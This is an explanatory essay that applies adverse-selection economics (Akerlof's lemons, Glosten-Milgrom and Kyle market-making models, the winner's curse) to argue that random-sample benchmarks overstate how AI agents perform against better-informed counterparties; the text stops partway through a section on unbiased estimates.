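# AI agents facing better-informed counterparties: random test data, adverse selection and pricing

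## Random test cases and counterparties who choose what to offer

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for its owner with little supervision. Owners have begun to let agents approve payments, buy goods, trade and negotiate. Before release, developers score an agent on a set of test cases, which they normally choose without that agent in mind. After release, the person or firm on the other side of each transaction, its counterparty, influences which cases reach the agent and which of its offers become deals. Some counterparties know more than the agent does. Dealers in financial markets have long faced this problem, and economists have had a theory of it since the 1970s.

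Suppose a company has an agent that checks suppliers' invoices and approves or rejects each one. Its developers run it on a random sample from the company's archive and find that it errs on 2% of them. The company then puts it to work. Of its suppliers, 95% send whatever invoices their business happens to produce. The other 5% have worked out which invoices the agent misreads, and send only those. If every supplier sends the same number, the error rate is

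0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 1.9% + 5% = 6.9%.

The error rate has more than tripled, although the agent has not changed and the developers made no mistake in their test. One supplier in twenty causes 72% of the errors. If only one supplier in a hundred had this knowledge, the rate would still rise by about half, to 2.98%.

The mix of errors also changes. An invoice checker can wrongly pay a bad invoice or wrongly reject a good one, and suppliers don't try to get good invoices rejected. If the 2% error rate in the test is split evenly between the two, wrongful payments rise from 1% of invoices to 5.95%, while wrongful rejections fall slightly.

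These percentages are invented, but checking invoices is a real job for AI agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of business agents, several of which handle invoices. One matches invoices to purchase orders, allowing for tolerances and earlier invoices, and others look for fraud before payment.

The 5% are informed counterparties, who know something about the value of the deal, or about the agent's errors, that the agent does not. The rest are uninformed and deal for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. The informed share, written μ, is the fraction of arriving counterparties who are informed, here 0.05. What can an owner learn from a benchmark score when deploying an agent among people who know more than it does?

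### What a random test measures

The standard way to score an agent is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) evaluation. The evaluator draws every case from one fixed distribution, and no draw depends on the others. Nobody selects a case with the agent in mind. For the invoice checker, the distribution might be last year's archive, with each invoice equally likely to be drawn.

The average score on such a sample is a sound estimate of the average across the population it was drawn from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions that the evaluator might have asked. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population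 of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is the better target for an owner who plans to use the agent on new invoices. Its margin of error is wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), language-model researchers know only the statistical conditions for a valid test well. The test needs enough items, the items should be an i.i.d. or at least representative sample, and the test set should be independent of whoever takes the test. Psychologists also require, among other things, criterion validity, which means that a score that stands in for a real-world ability must correlate with that ability. In Freiesleben's example, if someone chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning scores, those scores should correlate with how well models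 fill in tax forms.

A real invoice test shows how far the statistical conditions go. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, had language models build agents for seven business tasks, one of which was to review supplier invoices against contracts and company policy and flag anomalies. They scored the finished agents on 60 invoices that the builders had never seen. The best result, from agents that the model Claude Opus 5 built, was 97%, and the measure is a strict one: for each invoice it counts the lowest score among three separately built agents. (It is not quite an accuracy rate, since a language model grades a fifth of it.)

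The same experiment shows why the test set should be independent of the agents' builders. In one setting, the builders wrote their own tests and used them to improve their agents. Across the seven tasks, agents built by Claude Opus 4.8 gained an average of 16.9 points on these tests but only 3.2 points on the held-out cases. A held-out set removes this inflation, but it doesn't account for suppliers choosing what to submit, because no supplier helped choose the 60 invoices.

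Sixty invoices is also a small sample. An agent that errs on 2% of invoices has about a 30% chance of making no mistakes on 60 of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formula for error bars suits benchmarks with thousands of examples but gives poor estimates of uncertainty on small ones. If the agent errs on 2% of a random sample of 10,000 invoices, the 95% confidence interval narrows to roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. But 6.9% lies far outside that interval, and a larger sample would only narrow it further around 2%.

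The test estimates the error rate on one population of cases, but the agent works on another, which is a different problem from sampling error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a benchmark that finds no harm supports no conclusion about deployment without a "linking assumption" that connects the test distribution to the deployment distribution. The paper compares public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and finds the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because the comparison covers ordinary traffic, it doesn't show how much the tests differ from what hostile users send, which is the difference that matters to an owner worried about informed suppliers.

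There is some evidence that a benchmark may at least show which of two agents is better. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that an average score on familiar cases does not directly predict results on similar new cases, cases from other domains or cases that users have adversarially reworded. In the planning competition where its evidence is strongest, scores were 11.3 points lower on private cases than on public ones, but the ranking of the teams stayed largely the same.

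Counterparties' choices about what to offer can even reverse a benchmark's ranking. A rival invoice checker could err on 4% of random invoices without suppliers being able to predict which ones. Its error rate would stay at 4% in use, while the rate for the checker that won the benchmark would rise from 2% to 6.9%.

### Market makers and used cars

In finance, a market maker is a dealer who will trade with anyone at posted prices, buying an asset at one price, the bid, and selling it at a higher one, the ask. The difference between the two prices is the spread. A dealer who bids 99 for a share and asks 101 has a spread of 2 and a half-spread of 1, and earns 2 whenever one customer sells a share and another buys one.

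Many customers, such as a retiree who needs cash or a pension fund with contributions to invest, trade for reasons unrelated to what the share is worth. In finance they are called liquidity traders or noise traders. A customer who has learned that the share is worth 110 will also buy at 101, and the dealer loses 9. The dealer cannot tell the two kinds of customer apart, so the spread that everyone pays has to cover the losses to the informed ones.

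An invoice checker is in a similar position, although it quotes no prices. Its approval rule is effectively a standing offer to pay any invoice that passes, and suppliers decide when to accept that offer.

Adverse selection is the tendency of informed counterparties to accept the deals that are bad for the other side. The best-known account of it, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is a good one or, in American slang, a lemon. Buyers cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars on sale are lemons.

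The argument becomes sharper with numbers. In Akerlof's model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so for every car there is a price that would leave both sides better off. Now let buyers offer a price p, no higher than 2, for any car:

- Owners sell only if their car is worth p or less to them, so the cars on offer have qualities between 0 and p.
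- The average quality of those cars is p/2.
- To a buyer, the average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price.

Cutting the price does not help, because owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them as it falls. At a price above 2, every owner is willing to sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no cars are sold at any price.

The market collapses because owners know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. If owners did not know either, both sides would treat every car as average, worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and they could agree on a price in between.

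A buyer might first test a random sample of all the cars in town and correctly find an average quality of 1, worth 1.5 to the buyer. An offer of 1.2 would then seem to gain an average of 0.3 per car. But at that price, sellers offer only cars with a quality of 1.2 or below. These are worth an average of 0.9 to the buyer, who therefore loses an average of 0.3 per car. The sample accurately described the cars in town, but the buyer needed to know about the cars for sale. An owner who relies on an i.i.d. score is in much the same position.

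Akerlof took the term "adverse selection" from insurance, where people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy cover. One textbook he quotes links it to the customer's "freedom to buy or not to buy", which a random test leaves out. Akerlof's evidence for insurance was thin. In a 1956 survey, 63% of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31% of those over 65. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people lose an employer's group policy when they retire.

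### Common value and private value

How much a counterparty's knowledge can hurt an agent depends on whether the item has private or common value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives an example of each. A dinner with a celebrity, sold at a charity auction, has private value because each bidder values it by their own enjoyment, which doesn't change when they learn what others would pay. A raw diamond has common value for the dealers who bid on it because each of them would cut it and sell the stones at the same resale prices. The dealers differ only in how well they can estimate those prices.

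Winning the diamond means that every other dealer thought it was worth less, which suggests that the winner overestimated its value. A bidder who ignores this pays too much on average, a loss that economists call the winner's curse. The economist Robert Wilson showed that the problem gets worse when some bidders have better information than others, and that the worse-informed should then bid even lower or stay out. Bidders at the charity dinner don't need to lower their bids for this reason.

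Most goods have both private and common value. A flat has private value to someone who likes the floor plan and common value in its resale price. An invoice has mostly common value, because every pound the company overpays goes to the supplier. Office chairs may have mostly private value, because if they are as described, it hardly matters what the seller knows about the furniture trade. An agent's success with private values is only weak evidence of how it will do with common ones.

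### Selecting, fabricating and bargaining

Being better informed is not the only advantage a counterparty can have, and writers on AI agents often run several together.

A counterparty can select among cases that already exist. A supplier whose ordinary business produces invoices in two formats, and who uses the one in which the agent overlooks the discount line, is selecting. So is the owner who sells a lemon and keeps a good car. Adverse selection in the strict sense is this and nothing more. (Economists also keep it apart from moral hazard, a change of behaviour once the deal is in place, such as sloppier work after the checks stop. The line was less firm in 1970, when Akerlof noted that moral hazard in its broader sense included adverse selection.)

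A counterparty can also fabricate misleading cases. Akerlof describes how housewives in India had to pick stones out of rice from the local bazaar, because someone had deliberately added stones of the same colour and shape as the grains. If a supplier selects an invoice from its normal business, a large enough random test will contain some like it, however rare they are. But a fabricated invoice may resemble nothing in the archive, in which case random sampling won't find anything like it, however large the sample.

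Finally, a counterparty can simply bargain better. Say a seller will take no less than 60 for a machine and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These limits are their reservation prices, and the 40 between them is the surplus that a deal creates. Even if both sides know both limits, a buyer's agent that concedes too easily may settle at 95 and keep only 5 of the 40. Its owner is still better off than with no deal, whereas the buyer of a lemon can end up worse off.

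This kind of skill does not seem to be a fixed property of a model. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) tested ten language models on five games and found that a model's strategic competence varied significantly with the game and the opponent. Measuring that competence reliably also took far more repeated runs than an ordinary benchmark needs.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks mostly test whether agents can complete tasks or withstand opponents, and rarely test whether they protect the interests of the person they work for. Its own benchmark has 10,298 samples in six domains. In three of them, including bargaining, the risk is that the agent discloses something the other side can exploit. In the other three, including financial advice and shopping guidance, someone tries to steer the agent's decision.

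## How informed traders create the bid-ask spread

Market-making theory shows how wide a dealer's spread must be to cover losses to informed customers, and that sometimes no spread is wide enough.

### From Bagehot to Glosten and Milgrom

The idea comes from "The Only Game in Town", published in the *Financial Analysts Journal* in 1971 under the name Walter Bagehot. This was a pseudonym of Jack Treynor, as Richard Roll explains in the American Finance Association's *Jack Treynor, Modest Genius* (2017). Treynor argued that a market maker has to gain more from liquidity traders than it loses to informed ones. In a passage quoted in Roşu's *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), he says that a wider spread reduces the dealer's losses to informed customers and increases its gains from the others.

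Random trades lose money on average because the investor pays the market maker's spread. Many investors missed this, according to the summary of the reprint of Treynor's *The Only Game in Town* (1995). They reasoned that if random trades are as likely to win as to lose, trades based on any information at all should do better. Treynor's *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?* (1981) describes a mistake even closer to the one in agent testing. Traders naturally assume that the person on the other side is a random draw from all investors, when that person comes from the much smaller group who have a reason to trade. Treynor thought this mistake cost traders far more than commissions and taxes.

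Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, turned the idea into a pricing problem. A dealer who bids 99 for a share and asks 101 gives everyone the right to sell it at 99 or buy it at 101. These rights are a put option and a call option, which people normally pay for. The dealer gives them away, and informed traders use them only when it is profitable. An option is worth more when prices move around more, so in Copeland and Galai's theory the spread widens with the variance of returns. It also narrows as the market becomes more active. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) points out that a trader whose information is worth less than the cost of crossing the spread does not trade. For example, someone who knows that the share is worth 100.50 would not buy it at 101.

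In Copeland and Galai's model, private information becomes public immediately after each trade. In Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985), it stays private through a long series of trades, so the dealer has to learn from the trades. ("Specialist" was the New York Stock Exchange's name for its market makers.) Their dealer has no costs, unlimited stock and cash, and no aversion to risk, and competition keeps the dealer's expected profit at zero. Other theories attributed the spread to the dealer's costs or the risk of holding stock. Glosten and Milgrom's model leaves out both and still produces a spread, which shows that private information alone is enough to create one, though they did not claim it was the only cause.

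### Working out the quotes

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one unit. The share of customers who are informed, μ, is 0.2. Informed customers know the value, so they buy if it is 100 and sell if it is 0. The others are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the value. The dealer knows these probabilities but doesn't know the value or which customers are informed.

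If the asset is worth 100, all the informed customers and half the others buy. The chance that the next customer buys is therefore

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If it is worth 0, only uninformed customers buy, and the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the asset is worth 100, given that a customer has just bought it:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

So when a customer buys, the asset is worth 60 on average, and the dealer has to ask 60 to break even. When a customer sells, it is worth 40 on average, so the dealer bids 40. A dealer who asked 50, the average value over all occasions, would lose 10 per sale on average. A dealer who asked 65 would lose the business to a rival asking 62, and competition would bring the price down to 60.

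Glosten and Milgrom describe this as a price the dealer does not regret, because the bid and ask each allow for what the dealer will learn from a trade at that price. The spread here is 20. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) sets out that, in this two-value case, the spread equals the informed share times the distance between the two values. If nobody were informed, the dealer would both buy and sell at 50.

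Suppose now that the dealer picks some other half-spread h, asking 50 + h and bidding 50 − h. Uninformed customers are as likely to buy when the asset is worthless as when it is worth 100, so the dealer earns an average of h from them. An informed customer pays 50 + h for something worth 100, or gets 50 − h for something worth nothing, and either way the dealer loses 50 − h. The expected profit per trade is

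(1 − μ)h − μ(50 − h) = h − 50μ.

With μ = 0.2 this is zero when h is 10, which gives the quotes of 40 and 60 again.

The formula also shows that an automated dealer can look profitable when a developer tests it on customers who buy and sell at random, yet lose money once some customers are informed. In the test μ is zero, so the dealer earns an average of h per trade. With a half-spread of 5, it earns an average of 5 per trade in the test but loses an average of 5 per trade when a fifth of the customers are informed. As with the invoice checker, a longer test would not reveal the loss.

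In this example, the spread deters no informed customers unless h reaches 50, because they know the value exactly and the two values are far apart. Usually, some informed customers know less, or know of smaller differences in value. *Asymmetric Information and Bid-Ask Spreads in the Eurocurrency Markets* (1987), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes that in such cases a wide spread discourages some informed traders from trading at all.

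### When no quote breaks even

So far the uninformed customers have traded at any price. Real ones can decide that trading costs too much. Let each of them accept a half-spread of h with probability 1 − h/H, so that half of them give up when h reaches H/2 and all of them when it reaches H. The expected profit per arriving customer becomes

(1 − μ)(1 − h/H)h − μ(50 − h).

With μ = 0.2 and H = 40, this equals h − 0.02h² − 10, which is zero at half-spreads of about 13.8 and 36.2 and positive in between. Competition drives dealers to the lower figure, since a rival can undercut anyone charging more. The break-even half-spread has therefore risen from 10 to 13.8, although the proportion of arrivals who are informed is the same. About a third of the uninformed customers now leave without trading, and the informed make up 28% of those who trade.

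With H = 30, the expected profit is roughly h − 0.027h² − 10, which is negative at every half-spread the uninformed might accept. The smallest loss in that range is 0.625 per arriving customer, at a half-spread of 18.75. A narrower spread loses more to informed traders, and a wider one drives away too many of the uninformed customers whose trades offset those losses. The dealer can avoid a loss only with a half-spread of at least 50, at which nobody trades. With an informed share of 0.2, H must be at least 32 for the dealer to break even while still trading.

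In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the market also shuts if there are too many insiders, or their information is too good, compared with how badly the other traders want to trade. No pair of prices then lets the dealer break even. Glosten and Milgrom call this the same problem as Akerlof's lemons. The market stays open if uninformed traders will trade at any price, because the dealer can always widen the spread until their trades cover the losses to insiders.

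Their numerical example shows that a market can also close on one side only. A share is worth either 1 or 11, and uninformed traders vary in how much they want it. If 30% of traders are insiders and the market's estimate of the chance that the share is worth 11 is one in five, the equation for the ask has no solution, so nobody can buy. The dealer can still quote a bid, because in this example a bad price deters uninformed sellers less than uninformed buyers. If the estimate is one in two instead, the equation has a solution, and the ask is about 7.9.

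A closed market tends to stay closed. The dealer normally learns the insiders' information from their trades. Without trades, the insiders keep their advantage and the dealer still can't offer a price. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that trading starts again only when the insiders leave or the information comes out in some other way. A customer who decides not to trade does some harm to later customers, who would have benefited from what the trade revealed. One remedy they suggest is to let the dealer lose money on some trades and make it back on others, for example by giving the dealer some monopoly power and capping the spread. They note that some exchanges had similar rules, possibly for this reason.

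### What the dealer learns from each trade

After the first customer buys at 60, the dealer believes there is a 60% chance that the asset is worth 100 and uses that belief to set new quotes. If the next customer also buys, the chance rises to 69.2%, so the new ask is 69.2. If the next customer sells, the two trades cancel out and the chance returns to 50%, so the new bid is 50.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. Purchases and sales cancel out in any order, so the dealer only has to count how many more customers have bought than sold.

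| Purchases minus sales | Chance that the value is 100 | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 60% | 50 | 69.2 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 60 | 77.1 | 17.1 |
| 5 | 88.4% | 83.5 | 91.9 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 99.2% | 98.9 | 99.5 | 0.6 |

The dealer learns little from any single trade, because four in five customers are uninformed. But if the asset is worth 100, purchases outnumber sales by three to two in the long run. It takes an average of 60 trades for purchases to lead sales by 12, and by then the price is close to 100 and the spread has nearly disappeared.

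The bid and ask don't have to be equally far from the expected value. Glosten and Milgrom give the example of a takeover that most people think unlikely, where insiders who buy reveal more than insiders who sell. If the chance of the high value is only 10%, the expected value is 10, and the same calculation gives an ask of 14.3 and a bid of 6.9.

A dealer who does not learn from the trades and keeps quoting 40 and 60 still breaks even on average if customers have nowhere else to go, as the formula h − 50μ implies. But suppose a rival has been learning from the trades and now quotes 98.9 and 99.5. Sellers all go to the rival, while buyers, informed or not, go to the dealer asking 60, who loses about 40 on each sale. An agent whose prices stay fixed after its release could be in this dealer's position.

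Trades in Glosten and Milgrom's model carry more information when more traders are informed. If μ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the opening spread would be 10 instead of 20. But a purchase would multiply the odds by only 1.22, and the dealer would need about 230 trades on average to become 99% sure, instead of 60. Doubling the informed share roughly doubles the spread at any given belief and cuts the learning time to about a quarter.

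They also prove, more generally, that as long as trading is reasonably balanced between buyers and sellers, the expected number of trades multiplied by the square of the average spread has an upper limit. This limit depends on how uncertain the asset's value is, not on the number of insiders. If insiders widen the spread today, it has to be narrower later, provided that people keep trading.

### An insider who chooses how much to trade

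Customers in Glosten and Milgrom's model trade one unit or nothing. An informed counterparty can often choose the quantity too, as in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). The simplest version of Kyle's model has a single auction, in which one insider knows what the asset is worth and noise traders buy or sell a random amount. The market makers see only the total of all the orders and set one price, equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

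The noise traders give the insider cover. When a large buying order comes in, the market makers can't tell whether the insider has good news or the noise traders happen to be buying, so they raise the price by less than they would if they knew. Kyle shows that there is an equilibrium in which the price moves in proportion to the total order:

price = p₀ + λ × (total order),

where p₀ is the price that everyone expected beforehand and λ is the price impact, the amount by which each extra unit raises the price.

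The insider has to think about λ too, because a larger order makes every unit more expensive. If the asset is worth v and the insider buys x units, the expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ. The market makers know that the insider trades this way and work out how much of a typical order comes from information. The two calculations agree when

λ = σ_v / (2σ_u),

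where σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value, a measure of how much the insider may know, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. Prices move more when there is more to know, and less when there are more noise traders to hide among. Kyle presents this as a rigorous version of Bagehot's story: market makers protect themselves by making it costlier to trade in size.

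Suppose a share has an expected value of 50, with σ_v = 10 and σ_u = 1,000 shares. Then λ = 10/2,000 = 0.005, so an order for 200 shares moves the price by 1. If the insider learns that the share is worth 60, the best order is 10/(2 × 0.005) = 1,000 shares. Noise traders are as likely to buy as to sell, so the insider expects a price of 55 and a profit of 5 × 1,000 = 5,000.

The insider's actual profit depends on what the noise traders do. If they sell 1,000 shares, the orders cancel, the price stays at 50 and the insider makes 10,000. If they buy 1,000, the market makers see an order for 2,000 shares and set the price at 60, and the insider makes nothing. On average, the insider makes 5,000 per auction, the noise traders lose 5,000 and the market makers break even.

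The expected price of 55 is halfway between what everyone believed and what the insider knows. In the single auction, half the insider's information always gets into the price, however much noise trading there is. If the noise traders doubled their orders, λ would halve, the insider would trade twice as much and make twice the profit, and prices would be just as informative. When Kyle allows a series of auctions, the insider spreads the trades out and the information gets into the price gradually. In the limit of continuous trading, all of it is in the price by the end.

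A dealer who offers one price for any quantity is in effect setting λ to zero. An insider would then buy as much as the dealer was willing to sell.

### A dealer who does not know the informed share

All these calculations assume that the dealer knows how many traders are informed. Glosten and Milgrom state explicitly that their dealer need not know who is an insider but does know the probabilities of insiders and others arriving. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008), a review, calls this assumption not necessarily very realistic and notes that Kyle's model makes a similar one.

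In the two-value example, a dealer who thinks μ is 0.1 charges a half-spread of 5. If μ is really 0.2, the dealer loses an average of 5 on the opening trade, and each further percentage point by which the dealer underestimates μ adds 0.5 to that loss. The dealer also learns too slowly from trades. After a customer buys one unit, the dealer asks 59.9 for the next, although a second purchase would imply that the asset is worth 69.2 on average.

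A test on uninformed customers can't show what share of traders are informed. The trades themselves give some clues. Glosten and Milgrom note that if insiders tend to be active when volume is high, a dealer who sees unexpectedly high volume should suspect that more of them are trading and widen the spread. Computer scientists have built market makers that learn from orders, but some still assume the informed share is known. In *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*, Das lets the asset's value jump from time to time without telling the dealer how far or in which direction. The dealer learns the new value from the orders, but needs the informed share to interpret them. *ZeroSwap* (2023) goes further, with an algorithm that sets quotes from trading data without a model of the market.

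Informed traders may also exploit a dealer who learns from trades but misjudges why people are trading. *Dynamic Learning and Market Making in Spread Betting Markets with Informed Bettors* (2022) studies a bookmaker who sets a line, such as a points margin, and moves it as people bet on either side. A bettor who knows the likely result can bluff by betting on the wrong side to move the line, then bet on the right side at a better price. The paper finds that a bookmaker who updates by Bayes' rule but ignores bluffing is typically vulnerable to this and can lose very large amounts.

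The spread also depends on how accurately the dealer sees trades. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* considers a dealer who sometimes mistakes a purchase for a sale, or the reverse, because the system hides traders' actions to protect their privacy. If the dealer misreads one trade in ten, the spread in the two-value example falls from 20 to 16. Informed and uninformed traders both gain, and the dealer bears the whole cost.

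### More informed traders, faster learning

Glosten and Milgrom proved that at any given moment, for a given history of trades, the spread is wider when a larger share of traders is informed. They warned against reading this as a comparison between whole markets, because the history itself depends on how many traders are informed. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) still takes it as an axiom that the spread rises with the share of informed traders.

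In Glosten and Milgrom's model the asset's value never changes, so the dealer eventually learns it and the spread disappears. Roşu lets the value move by a random amount before every trade, so the dealer always has something new to learn. The long-run spread is then twice the standard deviation of one of these movements, whatever share of traders is informed.

When few traders are informed, a purchase probably comes from someone who knows nothing, which narrows the spread. But the orders also carry so little information that the dealer has only a vague idea of the value. If the buyer is informed, the true value may be far above the quotes, which widens the spread. These two effects cancel exactly because the dealer's uncertainty settles down only when each trade removes as much of it as each movement in value adds. The size of the movements doesn't depend on how many traders are informed,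 so neither does the amount the dealer learns from a trade, which sets the spread.

The spread can take many trades to settle at its long-run level. In one of Roşu's examples, the value moves with a standard deviation of 1, and the informed share suddenly doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Before the change, the spread is 2 and the dealer's estimate of the value has a standard deviation of 12.6. The spread jumps at once to nearly 4, then narrows as the dealer learns faster. It is about 2.2 after 100 trades and eventually returns to 2, while the standard deviation of the dealer's estimate falls to 6.3. A dealer who didn't notice the change and kept the spread at 2 would lose money in the meantime.

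To get exact formulas, Roşu assumes that the dealer approximates beliefs about the value with a bell curve. In simulations without this shortcut, average spreads were within about 4% of the formula's when 1% to 90% of traders were informed. Other assumptions matter more. The result no longer holds if the value must stay within fixed limits, or if the dealer regularly receives outside news about its level, because the dealer's uncertainty then can't grow large enough when few traders are informed. It also changes if several trades happen between movements in value. The dealer then has more time to learn, and the average spread falls as the share of informed traders rises.

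*The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) covers dealers' profits instead of the spread, using a simulated market in which several market makers compete and learn their quoting strategies by trial and error. Informed orders hurt the market makers most when informed trading was rare. As it became more common, profits tended to rise, though unevenly. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin attribute this to informed trades keeping market prices closer to the true value. An invoice checker that never finds out which of its approvals were mistakes doesn't get this benefit.

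## Why an average over random cases does not predict results on selected ones

The invoice checker, the used-car buyer and the market maker all do worse in use than a test on random cases suggests. The same formula gives the size of each gap and separates what the test can measure from what it cannot.

### The covariance identity

Let g(x) be the agent's gain on case x, and a(x) the chance that the counterparty goes ahead with it. E[g] and E[a] are their averages over randomly drawn cases. A case affects the agent's results only if the counterparty goes ahead, so the average over completed deals weights each case by a(x):

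average gain on completed deals = E[g × a] / E[a].

The covariance of g and a measures how far they rise and fall together. By definition, Cov(g, a) = E[g × a] − E[g] × E[a]. Substituting this for E[g × a] gives

average gain on completed deals = E[g] + Cov(g, a) / E[a].

An i.i.d. test estimates only E[g], because the covariance term depends on the counterparties' choices and the test contains none. If counterparties go ahead for reasons unrelated to the agent's gain, the term is zero and the benchmark score is a fair forecast. Under adverse selection, the term is negative. It can also be positive, for example if customers mostly drop out when a shop's agent has misunderstood their order and the shop would have lost money on it.

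The formula also covers counterparties who choose what to submit. Here a(x) is how often a case arrives, relative to its share of the test population. In the invoice example, the checker misreads 2% of the archive, and 5% of suppliers send only invoices that it misreads. The misread invoices arrive at 0.95 + 0.05/0.02 = 3.45 times the rate their share of the archive would imply, and all others at 0.95 times. The average of a(x) over the archive is still 1, so the covariance between errors and a(x) is 0.02 × 3.45 − 0.02 = 0.049. Adding 4.9 points to the benchmark's 2% gives the 6.9% error rate.

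Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2024) write a dealer's expected profit in the same form in *Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets*. Their "adverse selection cost" is the covariance between the asset's value and the chance of a sale, divided by the average chance of a sale. For the dealer with an asset worth 0 or 100 and a fifth of customers informed, this cost is 10 per sale, which equals the half-spread at which the dealer breaks even.

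Survey statisticians know the identity well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces it to work from 1954 on the bias of ratios. Pollsters see only the people who chose to answer and want to estimate the average for everyone. People who test agents have the opposite problem, because they see a random sample of all cases and want to estimate the average for the cases that counterparties will choose.

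Meng splits the covariance term into a product,

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where f is the share of the population in the selected group, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and ρ is its correlation with being selected. Small correlations matter a great deal when f is small. Meng estimates that in a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between backing Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400.

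The product also limits how much harm selection can do. A correlation cannot go below −1, so the average gain on completed deals can fall below E[g] by at most σ√((1 − f)/f). A random test measures σ, the standard deviation of the agent's gains, but not f, the share of cases that counterparties go ahead with. The shortfall is at most one σ if they go ahead with half of all cases, but can be almost ten σ if they go ahead with one in a hundred. The limit fails if counterparties fabricate cases that lie outside the tested population.

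### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

The best-known illustration is a problem that reduces Akerlof's car market to one buyer and one seller. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, gave it to business students, and Thaler (1988) reprints it in *The Winner's Curse*. Company A wants to buy Company T, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. A share in T is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its present owners, with every value equally likely, and always 50% more than that to A. A must make a single offer before the result of the exploration comes in. T's owners will know the result when they answer, and they accept any offer that at least matches what the share is worth to them.

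Suppose A offers 60. The average share is worth 50 to its owners and 75 to A, so A would earn 15 on average if the owners always accepted. But they accept only if the share is worth 60 or less to them. Such shares are worth 30 on average to the owners and 45 to A, so A loses 15 on average when its offer is accepted. In the identity, the chance of acceptance is 0.6 and the covariance is −18, which gives 15 − 18/0.6 = −15.

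| Offer | Average gain over all companies | Chance of acceptance | Average gain on companies bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 20% | −5 |
| 40 | 35 | 40% | −10 |
| 60 | 15 | 60% | −15 |
| 80 | −5 | 80% | −20 |

If A's offer of up to 100 is accepted, what A gets is worth on average only three-quarters of the price, as with Akerlof's cars, so A's best offer is zero.

A developer could test an agent that offers 60 by averaging its gain over randomly drawn companies, whether or not the owners would have sold. With 100 companies, the standard error of the average gain is 4.3, and the true result on completed purchases is about 7 standard errors below the estimate. With 10,000 companies, the standard error falls to 0.43 and the gap grows to 69 standard errors. The estimate is still 30 too high, but the smaller standard error makes the developer more confident in it. *The Persistent Non-Response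 Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same pattern for election polls. The error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size if the decision to respond is correlated with the answer and the proportion of the population in the poll stays fixed.

People find the problem hard. More than 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's participants made a positive offer, and most offered between 50 and 75. Experience helped little. In a later experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and found out the company's true value after each one. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less, and the average offer drifted upwards in the last few rounds.

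To test whether buyers overbid because they misjudge how the seller thinks, Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the seller. Participants chose a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Many still bid too much. Charness and Levin also rewrote the bids as plain lotteries, and about 80% of people then chose correctly. They conclude that people have difficulty reasoning about what will be true if a future event happens, in this case the acceptance of the bid.

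### Unbiased estimates and the winner's curse

Company A knows only the range of possible values, but an AI agent will usually have an estimate for the specific item. Suppose its estimates are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The agent has no other information about the value and offers exactly its estimate. The item is worth the same to both sides, and the seller knows its value.

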